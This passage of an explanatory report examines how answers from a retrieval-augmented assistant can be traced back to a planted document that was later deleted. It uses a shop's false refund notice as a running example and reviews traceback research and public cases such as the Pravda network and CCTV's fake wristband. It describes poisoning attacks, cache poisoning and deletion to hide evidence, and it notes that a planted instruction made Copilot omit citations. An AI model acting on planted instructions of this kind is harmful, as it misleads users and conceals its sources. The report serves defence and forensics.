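How long the false answer lasts depends on the expiry time, the period after which the cache discards an entry. If an entry expires a fixed time $T$ after the cache stored it, and the planted chunk leaves the index at $s_0$, the cache stops giving the false answer by

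$$s_0 + T$$

at the latest. In the opening section's example, someone deletes the notice on Tuesday at 17:00 and the index drops it at 02:00 on Wednesday. With an expiry time of 24 hours, an answer stored at 01:30 on Wednesday remains available until 01:30 on Thursday, more than 32 hours after the deletion. If the cache restarts the clock each time someone uses an entry, a popular question can keep the false answer available indefinitely. Without an expiry time, it stays until the cache runs out of space or the operator clears it.

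The same delay can also work against the attacker. If the cache stored the correct answer shortly before the notice appeared, customers who ask similar questions keep getting the correct answer until that entry expires. A document that is searchable for a few hours may then have little effect on the most common questions, which are the most likely to have cached answers.

The cache entry that Zhang and colleagues describe has no field for source documents. A citation can survive in the answer's text, but the operator can't look up all the answers based on a particular document. Clearing the whole cache removes the affected answers, but the system then has to generate the other answers again too. To remove only the affected answers, an operator would have to store the identifiers of the retrieved chunks with each entry.

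Recent research on cache poisoning concerns a different problem, which involves no planted document. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who sends the chatbot a question that leads the model to give a harmful answer. The question's embedding is close enough to an ordinary question's for the cache to treat the two as equivalent, so a later user who asks the ordinary question receives the harmful answer. In the paper's tests, the cache matched the two questions 86% of the time. The paper distinguishes this attack from those such as PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker changes the documents.

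The defences in these papers check for a mismatch between the two questions or their answers. The defence in *Similarity Is Not Validity* removes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest is closer to the new question, which would suggest that an attacker had added something. It blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of the poisoned entries while rejecting 5% of the legitimate matches. In the shop, the stored question came from an honest customer and contains nothing added by an attacker, so this check gives no grounds for rejecting the entry.

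*LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares answers instead. It generates about the first 20 tokens of a new answer and uses the cached answer only if its beginning has a similar meaning. This reduced successful attacks to almost zero and preserved over 90% of legitimate reuse. It works because an attacker usually wants an answer that differs greatly from the correct one. A false answer that differs only in the number of days could pass the check, even if the new answer came from the corrected index. None of the three papers tests a cached answer whose source document has been deleted.

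## Why is a deleted source so hard to trace?

On Tuesday at 20:00, a customer asks the shop's assistant how long she has to return a jacket she bought 60 days ago, and it tells her 90 days. On Wednesday morning the shop refuses the return and she complains. An employee asks the assistant the same question and gets the correct answer, 14 days, which matches the refund page on the wiki. The false notice was deleted from the wiki at 17:00 on Tuesday but stayed in the index until 02:00 on Wednesday, so the employee has no reason to think it ever existed. If a cached answer or memory entry had survived, she would at least have something to search for.

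### Three explanations that look alike

The model's incorrect answer of 90 days has several possible causes. An attacker may have planted a false notice and then deleted it. A colleague may have typed the wrong number in a genuine notice and deleted it after noticing the mistake. Or the model may have invented the number even though every passage it received was correct. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that a reported error can come from the model's training instead of an attack.

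Asking the question again does little to separate these explanations. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer on Wednesday changes the odds between a deleted plant and an invention by the factor

$$\frac{P(\text{correct now} \mid \text{planted and deleted})}{P(\text{correct now} \mid \text{invented})}$$

If the assistant is reliable when its documents are right, except that it invents a return period in some answers, it would do this whether or not someone had also planted a notice, so the factor is 1. If the employee instead believes that the assistant will invent an answer, say, 5% of the time if it invented the first one, and never otherwise, the factor is 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Under either assumption, the factor between a deleted plant and a corrected mistake is 1, because the collection is now the same in both cases.

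Asking many times can at least rule out a frequent invention. If the model invents the answer with probability $p$ each time, the number of questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing it again is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)}$$

That is 59 questions for a rate of 5%, but about 3,000 for a rate of one in a thousand.

Other customers' answers are more useful. If five people were told 90 days on Tuesday and nobody was on Monday or Wednesday, a document is a likelier cause than the model making up the same answer five times. The pattern still doesn't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake, since a planted notice and a mistaken one could have the same wording and be online for the same hours. The customer may also have misremembered the answer, or have something to gain by claiming that she was promised 90 days. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that users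 report errors honestly.

### Searching the knowledge base

Researchers have developed several methods for traceback, which means working back from a wrong answer to the text that caused it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG, treats traceback as a stage of defence alongside defences at retrieval, re-ranking and generation. Most published accuracy figures come from tests in which the planted text was still available.

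RAGForensics, which Zhang and colleagues present as the first traceback system for RAG, starts from a question and the wrong answer that a user reported:

1. It retrieves the top-k chunks for the question.
2. A language model judges whether each chunk tries to induce the reported answer. The prompt tells it to disregard its own knowledge and whether the answer is true.
3. The system sets aside the chunks that the model flags and retrieves the top k again.
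4. It stops once it has found $k$ chunks that the model considers harmless.

The researchers tested RAGForensics on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO against three attacks, each with five planted texts per question. They collected 50 wrong answers for each combination of dataset and attack. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the genuine ones. It remained at least 96% accurate when the attacker included the correct answer in the planted text or misdescribed the text's purpose. Raising the number of planted texts to 40 per question made little difference. The researchers did not test fewer than five per question, so the results don't cover planting a single document, which suits a temporary attack.

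RAGOrigin comes from largely the same team. It searches beyond the top k, because an attacker who plants several texts may have some just below the cut-off, ready to move up when the operator deletes the others. It works in five steps:

1. It ranks all texts in the knowledge base by their similarity to the question and divides them into batches of $k$.
2. It gives the model one batch at a time and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops when half of the batches tested so far have failed to reproduce it. The texts in those batches, usually a few dozen, are the candidates.
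3. It scores each candidate $u$ on its similarity to the question, $\text{ES}(u)$, on how well a smaller language model can predict the question from it, $\text{SC}(u)$, and on how well that model can predict the wrong answer from it, $\text{GC}(u)$.
4. It rescales each score to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the candidates, and averages the three:

$$\text{RS}(u) = \frac{\overline{\text{ES}}(u) + \overline{\text{SC}}(u) + \overline{\text{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

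5. A clustering program divides the candidates into two groups by this average, and RAGOrigin labels the group with the higher scores as planted.

In the main tests, Zhang and colleagues ran nine attacks on five datasets and collected 100 wrong answers for each combination. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of the texts correctly. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight GPUs.

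They also ran RAGForensics on the same two datasets. It was 95% to 99% accurate against five attacks that impose a particular answer, but only 22% to 58% accurate against four that make the system refuse to answer. The researchers believe that instructions in the texts planted by those four attacks misled the model acting as judge. The shop's notice imposed a particular answer, a false return period, so RAGForensics would probably have found it on Tuesday morning.

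### What a search finds on Wednesday

Both methods assume access to a knowledge base that still contains the planted text. We can only infer from their procedures what they would do after the text is deleted.

In the shop, with $k = 2$, RAGForensics would retrieve the refund policy and the page on delivery times. Neither supports an answer of 90 days, so the system would stop without flagging anything. That result is correct for Wednesday's collection, but it does not show what the collection contained on Tuesday.

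The paper's check for errors that come from the model would not help either. It removes the texts that RAGForensics flagged and asks the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it. On Wednesday there are no flagged texts to remove, and the answer is already correct. This would be the result whether the earlier wrong answer came from a planted text that was later deleted, a mistake that was later corrected, or a rare invention by the model, so an operator who took the changed answer as a sign of poisoning could be wrong.

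RAGOrigin might flag a genuine page. If its search stops as soon as half of the batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer, it stops after the first batch, with the same two pages as candidates. The clustering step always makes two groups, so each page would be in its own group. The refund policy would probably have the higher score, because it is about returns, and RAGOrigin would label it as planted. An operator who deleted every flagged page would then remove the correct one. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for errors caused by poisoning and treat recognising such errors as a separate problem, so an operator has to do that before running it. They report that RAGOrigin copes with changes to the database, but it can still only flag texts in the copy it searches.

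If a derived copy survives, either method could find the copy instead of the deleted source. In the ConfusedPilot example, a search or a citation would lead to Bob's document rather than Eve's deleted report.

A backup can make both methods usable again. If the shop had copied its index at noon on Tuesday, investigators could restore that copy separately and run the search on it. Recovering deleted embeddings from storage would help less, because RAGForensics and two of RAGOrigin's three scores require the text itself.

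Deleting a suspicious document as soon as it is found can destroy evidence, as can rebuilding the index immediately. The memory system for AI agents described in *MutMem* (2026) therefore keeps suspicious passages, labels them and records where they came from. In one test, attackers added 500 false passages in 100 groups of similar texts. The system did not flag the first passage in each group when saving it, but reclassified it as probably poisoned after similar passages arrived. It could do this because it still had the earlier passages for comparison. The system could not catch a single planted document this way, because no similar passages would follow it.

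### Replaying the original prompt

The prompt that produced Tuesday's answer contained the false notice. If the system stored that prompt, investigators can give it to the model again, even though the notice is gone from the wiki and the index.

Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, use this approach in RAGCharacter, which looks for the responsible words inside a passage. While the RAG system is running normally, RAGCharacter records each question, the identifiers of the retrieved chunks, the complete prompt, the answer, and the position of every chunk in the prompt. When someone reports an error, it hides parts of the stored prompt and has the model answer again:

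1. It looks for the wrong answer's wording in the retrieved chunks, starting with the highest-ranked, and hides the match. If the error disappears, the search is over.
2. Otherwise it hides up to five whole chunks, one at a time, and selects the one whose removal weakens the error most.
3. It repeats this with up to five sentences in that chunk and, if necessary, up to 12 shorter phrases.
4. It halves the best phrase up to six times to find the shortest part that still makes the difference.

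If the error persists, the program keeps that part hidden and starts another round, for up to three rounds in total. In the shop example, hiding the notice should change the answer to 14 days, while hiding the genuine policy should leave it at 90 days.

Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter with five attacks and six models. They measured how closely the words it reported matched the planted ones, using the F1 score:

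$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of reported characters that the attacker had planted, and recall is the share of planted characters that the program reported. The averages for the different attacks ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin scored at most 0.34, mainly because they return whole passages. Versions that Cui and Liu adapted to report shorter spans scored between 0.28 and 0.82 on the four open models.

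These scores are limited evidence of how well the replay step works. RAGCharacter produces two spans, one for the report and one that changes the answer when hidden. The F1 score uses the reported span, which the program finds by searching for the wrong answer's wording whenever it can. The tests also include only answers that matched a planted claim. Cui and Liu acknowledge that their method may favour attacks with explicit wording. If the assistant had told the customer "three months", a search for those words would not find "90 days", and the investigation would depend entirely on the replays.

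Deleting the notice from the knowledge base should not affect RAGCharacter, because its second stage never searches it. This too is an inference, and it assumes the investigators can run the same model. If the provider has replaced the model since Tuesday, the new one could give a different result. Even the same model may vary its answers, so one replay is weak evidence. If the assistant gives the false answer in 10 out of 10 replays with the notice and in none without it, chance is an unlikely explanation.

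### Measuring each passage's influence

Researchers have also developed more general methods for attributing an answer to parts of its prompt. The simplest is leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. This requires a separate calculation for every passage. *AttriBoT* (2024) offers approximations that need less computation, partly because they use smaller models, but smaller models gave less faithful results in its tests.

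*ContextCite* (2024) removes random combinations of passages instead. For each combination, it calculates the probability $p$ that the model would give the original answer and converts it to a logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which has no upper or lower limit. It then fits a linear model,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + \dots + w_n v_n$$

where $v_j$ is 1 if passage $j$ is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. The weight $w_j$ is the passage's estimated influence. The fitting method, Lasso, sets small weights to zero, which suits the many answers that depend on only a few passages.

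With two passages, all four combinations fit in a table. The probabilities here are invented.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "90 days" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and policy | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Notice only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Policy only | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −2.94 |

Adding the notice raises the logit by 5.98 when the policy is there and by 5.14 when it is not, so its weight is the average, 5.56. The policy's weight is −1.23, because it makes the false answer less likely. (Lasso would move both weights somewhat closer to zero.)

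Repeated text makes tracing harder. A sentence in the overlap between two chunks appears twice if the system retrieves both. Removing one chunk leaves the other copy in place, so leave-one-out can score both chunks as unimportant. Removing random combinations of chunks sometimes removes both copies. RAGCharacter can also hide both over several rounds, because the parts it hides in one round stay hidden in later ones.

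*TracLLM* (2025) extends this kind of attribution to models with very long prompts and lists the investigation of attacks among its uses. In the RAGOrigin paper's tests on Natural Questions, ContextCite correctly classified 64% to 76% of the texts as planted or genuine, and AttriBoT 53% to 69%. This task is hard for methods that measure influence, because a genuine passage can strongly influence an answer and one of several planted passages can have little effect of its own.

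### An alarm before the answer

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which checks the retrieved passages before the model answers, so it doesn't depend on someone complaining about a wrong answer. TRACE looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur in several passages.

TRACE measures how strongly each word in a passage influences the model's probability of continuing with "Yes, the answer is:". This requires the model's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the output, so TRACE works only with models whose internals are accessible. It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question, and keeps the five most influential tokens in each passage. If the same phrase appears among these tokens in at least three or four of the five passages,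 depending on the setting, TRACE repeats the measurement with that phrase as the expected answer. It raises an alarm if influential words recur again.

With sensitive settings, TRACE detected more than 90% of the poisoned cases for nearly all of the six models tested. Stricter settings kept false alarms below 10% of clean cases, but an operator can't get both results at once. With a compromise setting, three of the models averaged 88% detection and 13% false alarms. The false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 clean questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the same answer.

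TRACE would most likely miss the shop's notice, because it looks for phrases that recur across passages and the notice is only one passage. Chen and colleagues designed it for attacks like PoisonedRAG, which plant five texts per question. If the operator stored TRACE's alarm about such an attack on Tuesday, the alarm would remain after the deletion and could include the false answer. TRACE could also examine Tuesday's passages later if the operator had kept their text.

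The following table compares what the methods need. The last column is an inference from those needs.

| Method | What it needs | After the planted text is gone from the index |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Question, wrong answer, knowledge base with its texts | Fails without a backup from the time of the attack |
| RAGOrigin | The same | Fails without a backup and may flag a genuine page |
| RAGCharacter | Full prompt with chunk positions, answer, access to the model | Works if the prompt was stored |
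| ContextCite, AttriBoT | Full prompt, answer, the model's probabilities | Work if the prompt was stored |
| TracLLM | Full prompt, answer, access to a model | Works if the prompt was stored |
| TRACE | Retrieved passages, the model's gradients | Works on stored passages, or through an alarm stored earlier |

All of these methods need the text of the retrieved passages, so a list of chunk identifiers is not enough. But investigators can use the list to know which entries to look for in a backup.

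### What a citation proves

Many investigators will have no stored prompt and will have to start from the citation in the customer's answer. If it leads to an error page, as the link to Eve's deleted report did in ConfusedPilot, they learn only that the page isn't available at that address now. Someone may have deleted it, or a colleague may have moved it, renamed it or restricted access to it.

How much the link proves about Tuesday depends on how the system made it. If the model cites passages by number, as in Roitman's template, and software turns the number into a link using the index's metadata, the dead address must have come from an entry that was in the prompt. If the model writes the address itself, it may have miscopied it or made it up. In both cases, the model may have cited the wrong passage.

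A correct citation doesn't show that the passage caused the claim. The model might have answered from its training and then cited a passage that happened to agree. Several passages may also contain the claim, while the answer cites only one. Cui and Liu write that support is "not the same as responsibility." To test responsibility, investigators have to remove the passage from the original prompt and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with only the citation link.

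A passage can also cause a claim without being cited, as when a planted instruction made Copilot omit citations. The RAGForensics paper has a relevant measurement, though of explanations rather than ordinary citations. Zhang and colleagues asked the model which retrieved texts it had used for its answer and treated those as planted. With the two versions of PoisonedRAG, this method missed between 17% and 33% of the planted texts and implicated a genuine text in at most 2.6% of cases.

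Those omissions may not be errors, since up to five planted texts repeated the same claim and a model may well have relied on only some of them. But an operator who deleted only the texts the model named would have left the others in place. The low rate of false accusations also might not hold with one planted document and four genuine ones.

### One complaint, five kinds of record

The records the shop kept determine what it can find out about Tuesday's answer. The table shows what the shop could learn from each record alone, assuming that no backup of the index exists.

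| Record | Was a document used? | What did it contain? | Who wrote it? | Who else was affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Unknown, as the model may have invented the claim | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Citation | Probably in the prompt, if software made the link | At most a title | Unknown, unless the link includes a name | Unknown |
| Chunk identifiers for every answer | Yes, these chunks were in the prompt | Unknown once the chunks are gone | Unknown | Everyone whose answer drew on the same chunk, as a list of candidates |
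| Chunk text for every answer | Yes, and a replay of the full prompt can test its effect | The exact words the model received | Unknown, unless stored with the text | The same candidates, and a replay can test each case |
| Source version history | Unknown, as it doesn't record retrieval | Every saved version | The account that made each edit | Unknown |

The wiki's version history would mislead the shop if used alone, even though it looks like the most complete record. The customer asked her question at 20:00, three hours after the notice disappeared from the wiki. An employee who searched the history for pages that were online at 20:00 would find only the correct refund policy, and would probably conclude that the model had invented the answer. As with a Wikipedia snapshot, the employee needs the version that was online when the index copied the wiki, at 02:00 on Tuesday.

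The same problem arises when an attacker edits a page before deleting it. Suppose the notice contained the false period at 02:00 and the attacker changed it to the correct 14 days at noon. The last version before the deletion would be correct, and only the version copied into the index would explain the answer. Saving the chunk text avoids this problem because it preserves what the model received, even if the page later changes.

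With both chunk identifiers and version history, the shop can answer most of its questions. The identifiers show that Tuesday's prompt contained a chunk from a page that no longer exists. If the identifier includes the page's address, the employee can look up that page in the history, read the 02:00 version and see which account posted it. She can also list every other answer that drew on the chunk. If there are 12 and nine mention 90 days, the shop can contact nine customers instead of everyone who used the assistant that day.

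This would, for practical purposes, rule out a pure invention by the model, but it wouldn't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake. Wiki accounts can be shared or stolen, so the account's owner may not be the author. Even if the owner did write the notice, the records would look the same whether she had wanted to deceive customers or had confused the shop's policy with a supplier's and deleted the page when she realized her mistake.

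## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Companies, journalists, researchers and a propaganda network have planted content for AI systems to retrieve or remember, and chatbots have often repeated it. In a few cases, an experimenter or a website operator later took the content down openly. None of the better-known cases involves an attacker who planted false text, let it mislead people and then deleted it to hide the cause.

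### Planted and left in place

Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 prompts from 31 companies intended to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. The companies typically hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a prompt already filled in to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products.

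These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many assistants stored the entry or changed a recommendation because of it, and notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. A stored entry would stay in the user's account even if the company removed the button from its website. Users can look through their saved memories and delete the entry. Security teams can search their logs for such links, but Microsoft's instructions cover at most 30 days of raw data, so an entry can outlast the record of the click that created it.

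The other cases involve web pages that chatbots find through search. For a consumer rights programme on 15 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV had an industry insider invent a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, and promote it with software sold for this purpose. He generated more than ten fake articles, according to Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026). China Media Project (2026) reports that a popular chatbot soon recommended the wristband, and that several platforms did so three days later. CCTV did not name the chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes ordinary users outside the test who asked about wristbands and were recommended the Apollo-9 and told it had "quantum-entanglement sensors". Cheng's *Experts raise alarm on AI data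 poisoning* (2026) reports that CCTV also found companies using the technique for their own promotional articles.

Chatbots now describe the Apollo-9 as a fabrication. The personal blog aritang attributes this to the news coverage, which is now the main material on the subject, rather than to any new ability to detect fakes. The day after the broadcast, a video creator reportedly used the same method successfully with a different invented product.

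In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a single page on his personal website saying that he was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) repeated the claim, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Lily Ray, a search consultant who worked with him on the tests, describes the result in *The AI Slop Loop*, her essay on AI-generated misinformation. Germain's website had little traffic, so the result did not depend on a well-known source.

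His BBC follow-up, *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back* (2026), describes commercial uses of the same trick, including pages that play down health concerns about supplements. In May, Google added the manipulation of AI answers to its spam policy and called the change a clarification of existing rules. The following week, a search specialist got Google to describe him as good at building sandcastles.

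The largest operation of this kind is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, the audit covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and six other chatbots, and tested 15 false claims spread by 150 websites. It is less certain that the network was built to influence chatbots. The researchers who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic write only of a "potential intent" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

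Chatbots did better in a later test. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) reported that they mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, although AI summaries above search results did worse. The two tests used different claims, so the difference in results does not measure how much chatbots improved. The network's claims can also spread to other sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly cited Pravda sites. If the network deleted a page, any claim an editor had taken from it would stay on Wikipedia until someone corrected the article.

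Many of these successes involved subjects that no other page covered. No genuine page describes the Apollo-9 or ranks journalists by hot-dog eating, and Google blamed such "data voids" for Germain's result. A study reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) fits this explanation. Four AI search tools cited an invented concept within a week of the researchers' posts about it, but their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. A false refund period has to compete with a genuine refund page, so these cases probably overstate how easily it would reach users. The laboratory results for single documents are a better guide, since those documents did compete with genuine ones.

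### Planted and then taken down

Ray's test comes closest to a temporary poisoning. In January 2026, she published an AI-written article on her blog about an update to Google's search ranking that had never happened. She added that Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza". AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, including the pizza detail. ChatGPT also repeated it, but with a note that it did not match Google's formal communications.

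The article misled at least one reader who didn't know about the test. On 26 January, foxyalicia (2026), in *Google AI Reporting on Fake Core Update News Reports*, asked other members of a webmasters' forum why Google's AI was describing an update that wasn't on Google's own list. About 16 hours later, Ray replied that it was an experiment. By then she had told search engines to leave the article out of their indexes. She later deleted it because news feeds and other websites were spreading the story.

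Ray does not report asking Google or ChatGPT again after either step, so her test does not measure the deletion lag. Her deletion also could not remove the copies. PPC Land's *The AI slop loop* observes that a false claim copied often enough can no longer be traced to one origin. Foxyalicia had already seen several sites reporting a January update, though some may have invented the story independently, since publishers often write speculative articles about such updates to attract search traffic.

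Ray had come across a similar, earlier false story that nobody seems to have planted. Perplexity, an AI search service, told her about a "Perspectives" update in September 2025, citing AI-generated articles on two agency blogs. Months later, ChatGPT and Google's AI were still describing the update, and the articles remained in search indexes.

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye disease called "bixonimania" and described it in two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that no reviewer has checked. The invented lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and one paper said that it was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT nevertheless treated the disease as real, and that some scientists cited the preprints.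 The preprint server has since removed both preprints.

Several chatbots began to give corrected answers after the press reported the experiment in 2026. As with the Apollo-9, many articles now called the disease fake, so the corrections are little evidence that removing the preprints worked. Some answers may also have come from training data instead of a web search, and removing the preprints would not have changed those.

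The clearest observed case of false content having an effect after its deletion involves Google Scholar, a search index for research papers, rather than a language model's answers. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), researchers invented a scientist, had ChatGPT write 20 papers in his name and posted them on preprint servers. One server, Authorea, deleted the account and its papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting the citations from those papers.

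*When “Mt. AI” crumbles, ChatGPT can follow*, a consultant's case study published by GSQi, describes a site whose AI-generated pages Google had removed from its index as spam. ChatGPT still cited some of them, and the consultant suggests that it may have found them through Bing or another source. The pages were still online, so this was not a deletion, but it shows that removing a page from one index does not necessarily stop a chatbot from using it.

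### What a temporary attack needs in practice

An advertiser or propagandist benefits from a page for as long as it stays online, which may explain why the commercial and political cases involve no deletion. Deleting planted content makes sense mainly for someone who would be in trouble if others found it, such as Eve, the employee in the ConfusedPilot example.

| Condition | Ordinary safeguard | What the safeguard leaves open |
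|---|---|---|
| The attacker can write to something the system reads | Only a few people can edit policy pages, a second person approves changes, and the index reads only approved pages | An approver may be careless or dishonest, or someone may steal an account |
| The search finds the text for the right question | Questions about refunds search only the official refund page | A false edit to the official page |
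| Someone asks while the text is searchable | New text waits before it enters the index, and deletions reach the index quickly | Text that stays up longer than the waiting period |
| The source store keeps no old versions or backups | Page history and backups that editors cannot delete | The false answers themselves |

The first three conditions determine whether anyone gets a false answer, and the fourth determines whether the deletion hides the cause. Version history and backups therefore do not stop the attack, but they can deter an employee who knows that the company could recover the page and see which account posted it.

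A waiting period works specifically against short-lived documents. The shop's false notice was on the wiki for 32 hours, so it would never have become searchable if the index accepted only pages that had been online for 48 hours. However, a genuine change to the refund policy would also take two days to reach customers, unless a second person could approve it for immediate release. The operator would also have to restart the wait after every edit, or someone could insert the false sentence into an old page.

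Some of the conditions are easier to meet on the open web, and others inside a company. Anyone can publish a page on the web, and a personal blog doesn't have to keep a public edit history. But the page has to compete with other pages on the subject, and its author can't know when somebody will ask. Fewer people can write to a company's knowledge base, but there may be only one genuine page to compete with, and an employee may know that a colleague will ask about sales before Monday's meeting. However, the employee usually has to sign in to edit, and the system may record the change. The public cases on the web are therefore weak evidence of how often the attack would work inside a company.

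### What the missing cases can and cannot show

Most of the known cases came to light because the people who planted the content reported their own tests, as CCTV, Germain, Ray, Osmanovic Thunström and the Google Scholar researchers did. Microsoft and NewsGuard discovered other people's content, but they still had links in emails and live websites, respectively, to examine. If someone deletes a planted document and tells no one, it can't be discovered in either of these ways.

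An investigator inside the company then faces the difficulties described in the previous section, and an outsider has even less evidence. In a New York Times test that Ray cites, 56% of the correct answers in AI Overviews linked to sources that did not fully support them. A reader who is used to such links has little reason to suspect an attack when another one fails to support an answer. A company that finds an attack by an employee may deal with it privately.

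A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose there have been $N$ covert attacks, and each becomes public with probability $d$, independently of the others. The chance that none is publicly known is

$$(1-d)^N$$

This chance stays above 5% as long as

$$N < \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)} \approx \frac{3}{d}$$

If half of all attacks became public, an absence of known cases would make more than four attacks unlikely. If one in a hundred became public, there could have been almost 300. The true fraction, $d$, is unknown, but for an attack to become public, someone has to notice the wrong answer, connect it with a document, have the records to prove it and publish the result. If each of these four steps has a one in five chance given the ones before it, multiplying them gives a $d$ of 0.0016, and about 1,870 attacks could have happened without a public case.

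The calculation assumes that nobody has overlooked a published report, and a single one would change the count. It also treats all attacks alike, although a large, damaging attack is more likely to become public than one that makes a system give the wrong refund period. The lack of well-known cases is therefore some evidence against frequent attacks with serious and visible consequences, because at least a few victims would probably have had good records and a reason to speak. It is very little evidence against small attacks inside companies.

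A lack of news reports doesn't make an attack the likely explanation when a false document has disappeared. Employees often delete their own mistakes, and news outlets don't report that either.

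## Which records would identify a source that has been deleted?

The shop could have traced Tuesday's answer to the false notice if it had saved a few kilobytes when the assistant replied. It needed the text that the model received, and enough detail to link that text to a version of a wiki page and the account that posted it.

### The smallest sufficient record

| Field | Entry for Tuesday's answer | What it is for |
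|---|---|---|
| Question | "How long do I have to return a jacket?" | Matching a complaint to an answer |
| Time | Tuesday, 20:00 | The same |
| Chunk identifiers | Returns notice, chunk 1; refund policy, chunk 1 | Finding other answers that drew on the notice |
| Copy or hash of each chunk | "Customers may return items within 90 days" | Showing what the model received |
| Index version | Sync of Tuesday, 02:00 | Finding the right state of the wiki |
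| Source version and author | Version 1, with the name of the account | Finding who posted the text |

The system has to record the source version and author when it indexes the page, because the page may be gone from the wiki by the time someone complains. If the loader doesn't copy these details into the chunk's metadata, nobody can add them to the log later.

This record identifies the source. To test whether the notice caused the answer, investigators also need the answer, the full prompt and the model's version, because the replay methods described earlier depend on them.

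Copies of the chunks take up most of the space. A 512-token chunk of English text is about 2 kilobytes, at roughly four characters per token. With five chunks per answer and 1,000 answers a day, the copies add up to 10 megabytes a day, or less than 4 gigabytes a year. The system can avoid most of that by storing each distinct chunk once.

### What a hash proves once the text is gone

Some logs store a hash of each chunk instead of a copy. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. The same text always produces the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts that produce the same one.

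Suppose the log has a hash of the notice and the wiki's recycle bin still has the page. The employee can extract the same chunk from the page, hash it and compare the two hashes. If they match and the log entry is genuine, the model received exactly this text. She has to hash the chunk, not the whole page, and a single extra space would prevent a match.

If no copy survives, she can learn almost nothing from the hash, because she can't calculate the text from it. She can only guess the text and check whether its hash matches. If she is right that the notice read "Customers may return items within … days", she can try every number from 1 to 365 in an instant and find that 90 matches. If the notice began with "Shoppers" instead, none of her guesses will match, and she won't be able to tell which words are wrong.

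With a copy, she can read the notice instead of guessing what it said. She can also replay the prompt and search the assistant's memory and cache for text with a similar meaning. But someone could have edited the copy since Tuesday. A system can detect such edits if it stores each chunk's text separately and writes only its hash to the log, because edited text will no longer match the hash. The shop can also delete the text without altering the log, which matters when a customer asks it to erase her data.

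### Append-only logs and hash chains

A log is useful evidence only if the people under investigation couldn't have changed it. An append-only log accepts new entries but gives ordinary users no way to edit or remove old ones. A hash chain also makes changes detectable if someone gets around that restriction. Each entry $x_i$ receives a hash $h_i$ that depends on the entry and on the hash before it:

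$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, x_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. The test version in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses SHA-256. The first entry has no previous hash, so the fixed word "GENESIS" is used instead. To check the log, a program recalculates every hash in order and reports the first one that doesn't match.

A toy hash shows the effect. It starts at 1, and for each new entry it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the entry, and keeps the last two digits. Each entry is the number of days in one of the assistant's answers.

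| Answer | Days | Hash in the log | Hash if someone changes 90 to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 21 | 21 |
| Second | 90 | 37 | 61 |
| Third | 14 | 73 | 41 |

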